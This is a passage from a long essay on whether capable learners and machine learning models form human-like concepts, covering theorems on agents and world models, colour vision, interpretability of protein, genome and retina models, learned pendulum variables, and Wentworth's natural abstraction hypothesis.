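The colour robot can ignore weight because it has only one goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals has much less freedom in what it ignores.

They assume an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, always has at least two actions available and can see exactly which state it is in. The probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′ never changes. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomising. A goal may be a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several lists. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either carry out a series of repair steps or find an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest list. For every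 goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Anyone who can put goals to such an agent and watch what it does can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method is like offering someone bets on a biased coin. The agent must try action a in state s a total of n times, and can aim either for s′ to follow at most r times or for it to follow more than r times. Its first action shows which it has chosen. If the true probability of s′ following is 30% and n is 100, a perfect agent will choose "more than r" while r is small and switch to "at most r" when r reaches about 30, so we can estimate the probability from the switching point.

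If an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.5) on goals up to depth 101, its behaviour must reveal a probability of 50% to within 10 percentage points. Reducing that error to one point requires a depth of 10,001. But at depth 101, the permitted error for an event with a probability of 0.1% is about 0.6 percentage points, six times the probability, so a fairly competent agent may know nothing about unlikely outcomes.

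Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The recovered model's average error was still low, and it shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents could handle.

An agent that cares only about the next step is not guaranteed to learn a world model. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can be optimal for every one-step goal even if we can't infer any limit on the probabilities of outcomes from its policy. The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, without knowing how likely. An agent needs a world model only when its goals involve several steps.

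*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent may choose its actions partly at random, provided that δ is below one half, and its observations of the state may be partial or unreliable. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that don't randomise, choices between two lists of sub-goals are enough, and the error then shrinks faster, in proportion to log n/n.

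The extension to partial observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no deadline, so after its first choice the agent can wander at random until it has visited the right state often enough. It only has to know which of the two outcomes is more likely, and it may achieve its goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes notes that penalising delay might make the result false. He adds that the goals refer to the true states of the environment. If they referred only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent in a world where everything looks the same would not need to know anything about the underlying probabilities.

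### Shared predictions, separate concepts

These theorems seriously challenge the idea that capable agents may ignore whatever they like. But both begin with a fixed list of states, and the goals can refer to any state on it. If the list distinguishes heavy objects from light ones, so do some of the goals, and the agent has to keep track of weight. The proofs also recover each probability from goals that refer to its state, action and outcome. An agent that is competent at every goal involving colour but none involving weight would reveal only what it knows about colour.

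Two agents that are competent at all the same goals, and so make the same predictions, can still summarise the world differently. One might describe each of the robot's objects by its colour and weight. Another might record its colour and whether it is "matched", meaning either black and heavy or white and light. Both descriptions take two bits, distinguish all four kinds of object and support the same predictions. People could easily learn "matched" because it combines only two properties, but a similar concept combining thirty could be as hard to recognise as the odd-and-even rule for the blocks.

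A learner with little capacity might still prefer the description that gives simpler rules for change. If someone paints a heavy black object white, only one of the first agent's two entries changes, but both of the second agent's do. This preference would come from how the world behaves and how much the learner can store, and the theorems do not prove it. Richens and colleagues state that their method recovers the environment's true behaviour, not the model the agent itself uses.

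They also describe how two agents could agree on every prediction but disagree about causes. Suppose two features of a state, X and Y, change together. Almost any set of transition probabilities is compatible both with X causing Y and with Y causing X, and an agent can achieve all its goals without knowing which is right. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent would need to know this to cope with a sufficiently wide range of changes to the environment itself. Experiencing many environments may therefore make agents agree on how the world works more than pursuing many goals does.

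A wide range of goals helps with Wentworth's problem of translating human terms into a machine's. A robot that can sort objects by weight on request must be able to tell heavy from light, however it represents the difference. If it can also handle long sequences of such goals, people can work out what it expects to happen by offering it choices described in human terms, without looking inside it. The goals provide no such guarantee for Olah's microscope, because the robot may also make distinctions that appear in no human goal.

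## How sensors and non-human data decide what a learner can distinguish

A robot that earns points for sorting objects by weight still needs some way to weigh them. Goals determine which distinctions are worth keeping, but a learner can keep only those it can detect through its sensors or training data. Some machines now learn from data that no person perceives directly, so their concepts could differ from ours even if their goals and capacity were the same.

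### Ticks, raisins and receptors

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the German word "umwelt" for the part of the world that an animal perceives and acts on. His *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934) compares a tick to a gourmet who picks only the raisins out of a cake, because the tick picks out butyric acid, a substance in the sweat of mammals, from everything around it. Uexküll thought it was an illusion that all living beings inhabit one world, with one space and time.

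He also described how an eye with fewer visual elements divides a scene into a coarser mosaic, so a fly sees roughly what we see with much of the detail missing. This is milder than the difference in kind between the tick and the gourmet, each of which responds to something the other ignores.

Colour vision makes both differences exact. Suppose we describe a light by its strength at 31 wavelengths, every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700, and write the 31 numbers as a list x. Each of the three types of colour receptor in the human eye multiplies these numbers by its own fixed weights and adds up the results. If S is the table of weights, with three rows and 31 columns, the eye passes on only the three numbers

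r = Sx

Two lights x and x′ look identical whenever S(x − x′) = 0. This gives three equations in 31 unknowns, leaving 28 independent ways for the lights to differ without anyone seeing the difference. Screens rely on this when they mix red and green light to match a pure yellow. Most surfaces reflect neighbouring wavelengths in similar amounts, so many of the 28 hardly vary in everyday scenes. But when two lights differ in one of these ways, no amount of memory or computing power behind the eye can recover the difference unless something else in the scene reveals it.

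Adding a fourth receptor to our three adds a fourth equation and cuts the invisible dimensions from 28 to 27. A learner with all four can still tell apart every pair of lights that we can, so its colours refine ours. A machine with three different receptors in place of ours would also miss 28 dimensions, but a different 28. If all six sets of weights are independent, 25 dimensions are invisible to both the machine and us, and each misses three that the other detects. Some lights that look identical to us would then look different to the machine, and the reverse would be true of others, so the two sets of colours cross-cut.

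Different hardware doesn't always change what a learner can distinguish. If each new receptor's weights are a mixture of our receptors' weights, and the three mixtures are independent, the machine makes exactly the distinctions we do. Camera designers aim for something close to this.

### Would aliens have our science?

In *Extraterrestrial Science*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher extends the point from perception to science, which he describes as an interaction between nature and inquirers. He argues that aliens would study the same world, but their different bodies, senses, needs and societies would lead them to ask different questions. He concludes that we must presume their science to be as inaccessible to us as the science of our own remote future. *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science* (Vlerick, 2017) quotes a later book in which Rescher sees no reason why ways of thinking should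 be more uniform across species than ways of behaving.

By contrast, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, expected all evolving intelligences to share some basic ideas. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he starts from the fact that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. To manage them, he argues, it needs the ideas of a thing and a goal, which are easy to evolve and seem to have no easily evolved rivals. He adds a "sparseness principle", which holds that when two fairly simple processes produce similar results, the results will usually be identical. He concludes that certain ideas are so much simpler than anything else that could do the same job that every evolving intelligence will come across them.

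Minsky's evidence was a search through the simplest possible computer programs. He and his student Daniel Bobrow wrote small sets of rules for Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape. Of the first few thousand machines, some stopped, many erased their input and most got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. Minsky thought that a different way of counting would require a far more complicated machine, and that a mind would therefore find ordinary counting many times before it found an alternative.

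Arithmetic is also hard to change slightly. If 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 is zero, and 4 plus 5 makes 3. Such systems have uses in mathematics, but they don't work for counting sheep. If someone tries to leave out the number 4, they have to change all the other numbers to suit, and this changes only the numbers' names.

This is a good argument about arithmetic, and it doesn't depend on the senses, since a creature could count smells as easily as flashes. But it may not apply beyond arithmetic. Minsky only suspected that objects, causes and goals are isolated in the same way, and he called his arguments "very weak". He also granted that sparseness must fail somewhere, because complicated things have many variations, and that aliens far more evolved than us might have unintelligible concerns. Narens (1997), in *Surmising Cognitive Universals for Extraterrestrial Intelligences*,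 doubts even the arithmetic example, and thinks concepts based on continuous quantities are more likely to be universal than the whole numbers.

Rescher and Minsky may each be right about different concepts. "Dog" and "butyric acid" are much more complicated concepts than counting, and there are many other ways to divide up animals and chemicals. A stronger learner can also learn complicated alternatives that a weaker one can't.

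### Proteins and genomes

Rescher and Minsky had to imagine their alien inquirers, but biologists now train networks on protein sequences. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and a sequencing machine turns each chain into a string of letters. People can read the letters but can't tell from them what the protein does.

ESM-2, a widely studied protein language model, learns by predicting hidden amino acids, about 15% of each chain, from the rest. To find out what it has learned, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each pattern of activity in ESM-2 as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026), the autoencoder expands 320 numbers into 10,240 possible features. Researchers then compare where each feature is active with biologists' labels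 for the same proteins.

*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) found up to 2,548 features per layer of ESM-2 that corresponded to known biological concepts, such as binding sites and structural motifs, with up to 143 concepts covered. Individual neurons gave at most 46 matches per layer, for 15 concepts, because the model represented most of the known concepts in superposition, which hid them when neurons were examined one at a time.

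*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares two sizes of ESM-2 on 476 concepts from the protein database Swiss-Prot. A feature matched a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a feature is active in most of the places where the concept applies and in few others. Features matched 15–20% of the concepts in the version with 8 million parameters and 48.9% in the version with 3 billion. At least over this range, the larger network's features were closer to biologists' concepts, while the falling part of Olah's curve would suggest the opposite.

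At least 87% of the features listed for the larger network still matched none of the 476 concepts. The list had 20,480 features, and the best result was 2,677 matching pairs of a feature and a concept, so at most 2,677 features had a match.

That figure is a poor measure of how alien the network is. Biologists' labels are incomplete. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main database of short functional motifs in complex organisms held only about 350 in 2025, because identifying one takes so much laboratory work. Simon and Zou report that some features can fill in annotations missing from the databases. In those cases, biologists already knew the concept but had not recorded that it applied to a particular protein. Other unmatched features may be fragments of a known concept or by-products of the autoencoder.

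Some features that protein models learn may be new to biologists. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) found features that help to predict a protein's properties but have no known function, and they treat these as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* looks for features associated with a high melting temperature in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. It found known causes of stability, such as disulfide bonds, along with amino acids that nobody had linked to stability. These amino acids are still only candidates. If experiments confirm them, people will have learned something new from the network, though it will be more a new fact than a new kind of concept.

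The newer *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) gives descriptions, written by a team of GPT-5 agents, for all 16,384 features of a model with 6 billion parameters. The largest groups are structural motifs (3,096 features) and sites that bind other molecules (2,984). But a description is much easier to produce than a match, because a language model will usually produce some description of a set of proteins, using existing vocabulary. The descriptions would be better evidence if people could use them to predict where each feature will be active in new proteins.

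The strongest sign of agreement between ESM-2's relatives and human biology concerns protein shape. A protein folds, so amino acids that are far apart in the chain can end up touching. Biologists learned about these shapes from laboratory instruments, while the networks trained only on sequences. Yet in some of the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that link one position to another, up to 63% of the strongest links join amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. *From conservation scores to language models* reports these figures but warns that the networks may not rely on these links for their predictions.

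The genome model Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and learned from over 128,000 genomes containing 9.3 trillion base pairs, the letters of DNA, according to *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*. Goodfire, an interpretability company, worked with the Arc Institute to extract features from one of Evo 2's layers and matched many of them to standard biological concepts. One feature appeared to detect prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome.

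*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested that feature on other genomes. It was active exactly where the prophages were in some genomes, but noisy or active somewhere else in others. It averaged 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a classifier built on Evo 2 reached 0.680. The feature might be an imprecise detector of prophages, or an accurate detector of something that only overlaps with them. A name that fits well in the first few genomes isn't enough to determine which. The same doubt applies to many of the matches above, because a feature with an F1 of 0.5 could easily be tracking a category with different boundaries.

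### Telling sex from the back of the eye

Doctors can examine a photograph of a retina without a special sensor, and have done so for decades, but such photographs were not known to reveal whether the patient was a man or a woman. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported a network that could identify the patient's sex from them with an AUC of 0.97. The AUC is the chance that the network ranks a randomly chosen man and woman in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5. According to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), ophthalmologists do no better than chance at this task.

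Two years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out that nobody had replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, then trained a model on 175,825 photographs from the UK Biobank, a large health study, and obtained an AUC of 0.93. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, a review, notes that the model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, used 135,667 photographs from a mixed group of patients and obtained an AUC of only 0.80. The effect is real, but the highest figures probably depend partly on the particular collection of images.

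The researchers supplied the labels "male" and "female", so the category is entirely human. People did not know which cues distinguished the two, but they have since found some of them. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a method that uses only named features, such as the angles of blood vessels, the position and shape of the optic disc, and the colour around it. In young adults, these gave an AUC of 0.779. Women's retinas were on average greener and bluer, with a more oval disc, and one of the arteries ran closer to the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. Korot and colleagues' network also relied on the area around the fovea.

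The gap between 0.779 and 0.93 is a poor measure of what remains unexplained, because the two figures come from different groups of people and the simpler method combined its features in a simple way. The networks may be using cues that nobody has named, or adding up a very large number of faint ones. Teaching would help to separate these possibilities. If ophthalmologists could learn the named differences and then beat chance by eye, the distinction would be like the Wisconsin fishermen's habitats, something people can perceive but don't normally use. Whether they can learn it seems to be an open question. At present, the networks detect a known concept by partly unexplained means.

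### The hidden variables of a pendulum

Protein and retina data come with labels, but Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, studied which quantities a network would use to describe a physical system if nobody told it which to measure. They filmed or simulated nine systems, including several pendulums, a lava lamp, a fire and an "air dancer", the inflatable figure that waves outside shops. Each frame contained 49,152 numbers. Describing a swinging pendulum takes only two, usually the angle of the arm and how fast the angle is changing.

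The first stage trained a network to predict the next two frames of video from the last two, passing the data through a narrow middle layer. That layer still held far more numbers than necessary, so the researchers estimated how many independent quantities the numbers encoded by counting neighbours. If points lie along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours within it. If they lie on a surface, the number quadruples, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of 2^d. The second stage trained another network to compress the middle layer into the estimated number of variables.

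The method correctly gave four variables for a rigid double pendulum and six for an elastic one. The researchers had used a little human physics, rounding each estimate to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs. That rule would be wrong for some systems. For example, a later study, *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024), gives three dimensions for the wake behind a cylinder in a flowing liquid.

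A learner can find the right number of variables without finding the familiar ones. Chen and colleagues trained an additional small network to translate their four learned variables for the double pendulum into the usual ones, the angles and speeds of the two arms. The errors were about 10 degrees for the angles, and 88 and 127 degrees per second for the speeds. A standard linear compression to four variables did much worse, with errors of 29 and 46 degrees for the angles. So the learned variables contained most of the information in the usual ones, but in an unfamiliar form.

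As with the robots' objects, different sets of variables can distinguish the same states. The sum and difference of a single pendulum's angle and speed (in suitable units) describe it as fully as the angle and speed themselves. Chen and colleagues suggest kinetic and potential energy as another alternative, but this description is coarser because it doesn't show which side the arm is on or which way it is moving.

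For the fire, the lava lamp and the air dancer, there was no accepted list of variables to compare with the network's. The network's predictions were accurate and the researchers found its ranking of the systems by complexity sensible, but they left translating its variables into human physics to future work. The variables remain unexplained, and may be new physical concepts or scrambled versions of quantities like height and speed.

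Later work on simpler systems makes scrambling look likely. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) found that the original method's variables jumped within a single video, even for a pendulum. A modified method produced variables that changed smoothly, and one of them closely followed the angle of the arm, but they still didn't correspond exactly to the standard quantities. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* also obtained smooth, orderly variables by adding constraints to the training, and disorganised ones without them. Training for accurate prediction had not been enough to make the network's variables resemble ours, so the researchers had to add a requirement for smoothness, which human variables tend to have.

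### Filters, compasses and spectrometers

Instruments let people detect things their own receptors cannot. Uexküll himself classed telescopes and radios as "perception tools". Vlerick argues that people have gone beyond their umwelt altogether, since compasses detect magnetic fields and barometers detect air pressure, and we have organs for neither. He reasons that if everything in the world affects something else, every property eventually leaves a trace that some instrument can convert into a sight or a sound. On this view, evolution made some things harder for us to discover, but none impossible.

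The colour example supports him. Looking at two lights through a coloured filter changes the weights and gives up to three new equations. Looking through ten well-chosen filters in turn, and once without a filter, would give 33 equations, which is enough in principle to tell any two of the 31-number spectra apart. But the observer would have to combine 33 separate comparisons, while a machine with 31 receptors would get all the information in one look. A spectrometer makes the filters unnecessary but still leaves the observer with a column of 31 numbers. Instruments can therefore let people sense differences they otherwise couldn't, but people may still be unable to take those differences in.

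Our interests also shape which instruments we build. Vlerick points out that nobody can build a detector for something they have no reason to suspect exists, so discovery spreads outward from what the senses already show. Futurism's *A New Look* describes a thought experiment about the "Krikkits", a species like us except that it cannot sense light. They still develop advanced technology, but they develop astronomy late. Two sciences could in this way differ greatly for centuries before eventually covering the same phenomena.

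Vlerick concedes to Rescher that alien scientists might represent the world in ways we could never follow, even if we could represent all the same things in our own way. Similarly, someone who speaks one language may be able to express any idea in it without understanding other languages. This would be a bigger problem for Olah's microscope than for Wentworth's translation of human terms.

Observing the same world through different sensors helps only when a property leaves traces in more than one place. A protein's shape affects both its X-ray image and the pattern of amino acids that evolution has preserved, so crystallographers and language models can both find it. But an eye cannot distinguish two lights that differ only in a dimension it doesn't detect. For the same reason, the main theorem on convergence assumes that the learners share their observations.

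The senses of current machines are less foreign to us than those of Rescher's aliens or Uexküll's tick, because people designed the sensors and chose what to record. Chen and colleagues speculate that machines with senses we lack may discover variables "that we cannot imagine", but their evidence came from ordinary colour video. People can watch the lava lamp, read the protein sequence or look at the retina themselves, so a missing sense doesn't explain why they fail to see the unexplained patterns in these data.

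## The case that useful concepts converge

According to John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, learners with different capacities, goals and sensors have much less room to form different concepts than those differences suggest, because most details of an object have no predictable effect on anything far away from it.

### What survives at a distance

A gear is made of a vast number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox only requires knowing the gear's angle. Wentworth gave this example in 2021, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He also describes early scientists trying to predict the speed of a sled on a hill. Billions of things might conceivably affect it, including the phase of the moon, but controlling about a dozen is enough to get a consistent speed.

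One reason is chaos. Suppose some balls are bouncing around a box without losing energy. Any uncertainty about their starting positions grows with each collision, until nobody can tell where the balls are. Only the quantities that never change are still useful: the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box. If the uncertainty doubles with every collision, someone who measures the starting positions a thousand times more precisely can follow the balls for only about ten more collisions. After that, they can only use the same three quantities as everyone else.

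Wentworth splits his hypothesis into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a small summary can hold all the information that is relevant far from the system. The second is that people's everyday concepts are these summaries, and the third is that a wide variety of minds learn roughly the same ones. He considers the first two empirical questions and hoped to prove theorems about the third.

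### Alice, Bob and a box of gas

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probability of everything they might observe but may explain it with different latent variables. Both divide what they observe into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as two well-separated regions of a gas.

A latent variable Λ (capital lambda) is a mediator if it explains all the dependence between the parts. Once we know Λ, seeing one part tells us nothing more about the other:

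P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ is redundant if we can work it out from either part alone, which means that there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A natural latent is a latent variable that is a mediator and is redundant. In a photograph of a bicycle, for example, the bicycle's colour is redundant because any small patch of the frame shows it.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium very nearly meets both conditions. We can estimate it precisely by measuring either region. Once we know the temperature, measuring the molecules in one region gives us almost no information about those in the other, because chaos has erased any other connection between them.

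The workshop that explained the colour and size of the blocks meets only one of the conditions. Suppose two workshops make equal numbers of blocks. In the first, 90% of the blocks are black and 90% are large. In the second, 90% are white and 90% are small. Within each workshop, colour and size are independent, so the workshop is a mediator. But it isn't redundant, because a black block still has a 10% chance of coming from the second workshop.

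### Why a mediator contains everything redundant

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that if Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is redundant over the same parts, then Λ determines Λ′.

To see why, suppose we know Λ. The two parts are then independent, so anything we calculate from X₁ is independent of anything we calculate from X₂. But because Λ′ is redundant, we can calculate it from either part, and the two answers always agree. Independent quantities always agree only if neither can vary. Two people tossing separate coins will eventually get different results unless both coins always land the same way. So once we know Λ, only one value of Λ′ is possible.

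A natural latent is redundant, so every other mediator determines it. If Alice and Bob each have a natural latent over the same parts, each latent determines the other, and they differ only in their labels, like Celsius and Fahrenheit.

This gives a good answer to the argument from capacity. We can treat predicting one region of the gas from the other as an information bottleneck, with X₁ as the input and X₂ as the target. If Λ is an exact natural latent, then

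I(X₁;X₂) = H(Λ)

where H(Λ), the entropy of Λ, is the average number of bits it takes to record Λ. So Λ contains everything that one part reveals about the other, with nothing to spare. Extra capacity beyond this is useless unless the target changes, while a learner with too little would have to settle for less, perhaps by rounding the temperature.

### When translation is certain

Suppose Alice's latent and Bob's are both mediators between the same parts. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure of recovering her latent from Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural.

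The first half follows from the previous theorem. The second half holds because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. This would be a clumsy choice, since X₁ is a complete record of one region of the gas, but it is a mediator, because once we know X₁, seeing it again tells us nothing new about X₂. Bob could equally well use X₂, so Alice's latent must be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. This is the redundancy condition, and no weaker condition would be enough.

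The blocks example shows what can happen without redundancy. Alice explains the blocks by which workshop made them. Bob has never thought of workshops, and believes that half of the blocks are black, that 82% of the black ones are large and that 82% of the white ones are small. Both expect 41% of blocks to be large and black, 41% to be small and white, and 9% to have each of the other two combinations. If each block arrives separately, they can't tell which of them is right, however many blocks they see. Wentworth and Lorell trace this problem to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Bob's only latent is colour, from which Alice could guess the workshop correctly nine times out of ten, but never with certainty.

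Bob might still have thought of workshops, but nothing he has observed requires it. That changes if the blocks come in crates of 100, each filled by a single workshop. Any 50 blocks from a crate are almost certainly enough to identify its workshop, so the workshop is close to a natural latent over the two halves of the crate. Whatever Bob uses to explain the resemblance between the halves will now almost determine the workshop. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations this way. For 1,000 rolls of a biased die, comparing the first 500 with the second 500 gives a much tighter result than treating every roll as a separate part.

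### Two thousand flips of a coin

Most interesting natural latents are only approximate, so the theorems have to allow for error. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which for a coin is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

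The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The majority result is only roughly redundant, because the batches may have different majorities if the coin is nearly fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. A rough check agrees with this figure. A thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in serious doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. This happens 6% of the time and leaves about one bit of uncertainty, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

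In the approximate version of the theorem, the uncertainty left about the majority once we know the bias is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which here is 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. Without knowing the bias, the uncertainty would be one bit.

The majority isn't a natural latent, because the two batches also share information about how biased the coin is. The bias itself comes closer, but only if we round it coarsely enough that the two batches usually give the same answer, and finely enough that the rounded figure doesn't leave out information they share. With a million flips in each batch, we could round more finely, so even learners that all look for natural latents may make finer distinctions as they get more data.

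### From human concepts to machine concepts, but not back

If a human concept is a natural latent and the theorem's other assumptions hold, a stronger model's latents determine that concept but may also contain much more. For example, Bob could track the temperature of the gas and the position of every molecule in one region, and his latent would still be a mediator. Alice could recover the temperature from his latent, but nobody could recover the molecules' positions from the temperature. The theorem therefore supports Wentworth's hope of translating human terms into a machine's, but gives little support to Olah's microscope idea.

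Even a natural latent can be too large for a person to hold in mind. Trees of the same species share most of their DNA. We can learn nearly all of the shared sequence from any one tree, and once we know it, one tree's quirks are little help in predicting an unrelated tree's. So the shared sequence is roughly a natural latent, but it can be hundreds of millions of letters long. Learners could converge on a concept like this even if people couldn't grasp it.

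Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner raised another difficulty with the word "determines" in a 2023 critique of Wentworth's work. Information theory doesn't measure how hard a calculation is. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so a scrambled record can contain all the information in the original and still be useless to anyone who can't unscramble it. A machine's latents might likewise determine "dog" even if computing it from them is practically impossible. Wentworth agreed completely and said he had begun working on how minds encode their abstractions, but the 2025 theorems still deal only with information.

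### Where the assumptions break

The theorem can still apply to two learners with different sensors. Alice and Bob only have to agree about the two parts in question, and either of them may observe other things. If a person and a machine with a magnetic sensor can both see the colour and size of the blocks, the theorem applies to concepts that link colour with size, but not to concepts that depend on magnetism.

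More data or computing power is a bigger problem for the theorem, which assumes equal predictions, because a learner with more of either will usually predict better. Suppose X₁ is a message and X₂ is an encrypted copy of it. To a learner that can't break the cipher, the two strings look unrelated and need no latent variable to explain them, while a learner that can break it needs the entire message as the latent variable.

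Two agents can make close predictions, at least by one standard measure, and still have very different natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell found this themselves in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). In their example, a channel carries a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that it is noise, but each gives the other's view a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰. About 50 bits of evidence would be enough to change either one's mind. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while Bob's is empty.

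Wentworth and Lorell concede that these are intuitively very different beliefs, so the measure may be at fault. They later proved a limit, which they call "mediocre", on how far apart the latents can be if both learners construct them in a particular way. The limit loosens as the number of parts grows. The example also shows how a human concept could have no counterpart in a machine. If people believed that the channel worked but the machine had learned that it was broken, the machine would have no reason to represent the message people thought was getting through.

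The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to divide the world into the same parts. Chan, Lang and Jenner describe two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. If the parts are the two positions, the side is redundant, because either position reveals it. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The distance doesn't reveal the side, so the side is no longer redundant. Wentworth replied that physical causes act locally, which gives learners a strong reason to divide the world into neighbouring patches instead of variables that mix distant ones. The critics were unconvinced because the centre of mass is also a reasonable variable.

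Finally, there may be no natural latent to find. An exact one exists only if the parts always satisfy some constraint, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and are independent given that shared value. Single blocks from the two workshops have no exact natural latent, because colour and size are related but every combination of them can occur. As of September 2025, it was still unknown whether a looser, noisier kind of natural latent always comes with one of the kind in Wentworth and Lorell's theorems, with a comparable error. They thought they had proved that it does, but later found a fatal flaw in the proof.

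### Goals and the pixel game

The theorems leave out the learners' goals. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when systems share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems are similar. Its example is a game on a six-by-six grid of pixels. One player scores for turning the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for turning the edge white and the middle black. If both have to keep their programs short, the first will probably form the concept "top half" and the second "middle". These concepts cross-cut each other, like those of the colour and weight robots.

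Wentworth replied that each environment contains a discrete set of natural abstractions, and that narrow or weak systems use only some of them. He argued that a highly capable system with general-purpose skills must be able to use nearly all of them, though it may pick some up only when it needs them. Avoiding them, for example by simulating everything at the quantum level, would take enormous amounts of computing power or data. His view of sensors is close to Vlerick's. He noted that people can't see infrared or microwaves but came to find both concepts useful. He also said the hypothesis would be false if general-purpose, highly capable systems with different goals or constraints failed to converge.

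Wentworth argues that even someone who cares only about the position of one molecule in a gas has nothing better to use than the gas's pressure, temperature and volume. Because of chaos, he says, these capture all that an early measurement can contribute to predicting the molecule's position much later. His questioner pointed out that this contribution is close to nothing. When pressed, Wentworth agreed that natural abstractions depend on what an observer can detect. He expects this to matter less for general systems, which can build instruments and often have to prepare before they know exactly what they will need. He compares them to players who find out how to win a game only when it is well under way.

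This reply is plausible and fits the theorem by Richens and colleagues that agents competent at many goals must learn how their environment behaves, but it weakens the claim. The critic's other example is the dance honeybees use to show each other where to find flowers. People now understand the dance, but only because some of them wanted to and spent years studying it. If this counts as convergence, the hypothesis is that capable learners could acquire each other's concepts, and machines could still use many that no person has yet formed. Chan, Lang and Jenner add that larger minds may track things in more detail than people can handle.

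### Theorems without experiments

Wentworth and Lorell prove that natural latents are translatable, but they don't prove that learners will form them. Their reasons for expecting this are informal. A system with limited bandwidth should tend to use the smallest mediator, and a system that can't rely on any single input should tend to track information that is redundant across its inputs. They also cite measured similarities between trained networks, and the speed at which small children learn words. A child who needs only a handful of examples must have done nearly all the work of finding possible meanings before hearing the word. But children share a type of brain and a set of senses with the adults who teach them, so their word learning is much better evidence of convergence among people than among all capable learners.

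The theory has improved since 2023. Chan, Lang and Jenner complained, among other things, that the early theorems applied only in the limit of infinite distance, whereas a gear's rotation speed matters to someone nearby but not to anyone in another galaxy. The 2025 theorems work at finite distances and allow for errors. However, they don't prove the first of Wentworth's three claims, that the summaries are small. He once described that claim as more or less proved, but conceded to the critics that this was too strong.

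The critics also worried about the lack of experiments. In 2021 Wentworth had planned to build an "abstraction thermometer", a tool that would find the natural abstractions in any system so that researchers could compare them with human concepts. Two years later, nobody had carried out a major test. Wentworth answered that he had run some fairly simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, but that the details he was still working out made it hard to tell whether an experiment was measuring the right thing.

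## Whether training on human language keeps machine concepts human

Language models might share our concepts because they learn from text people wrote, which is a simpler reason than the one Wentworth gives. Perhaps nothing in physics singles out "cosy" as a useful concept, but people use the word, and a model trained to predict what they write next has to learn when they would use it. If this is right, language models could end up with human concepts even if other capable learners would not.

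### Words as a target

The robot that earned points for sorting objects by colour could ignore their weight. A model that has to predict what people write about the same objects must account for weight, because some people will complain that a box was heavy. The same applies to every other distinction that affects what people write.

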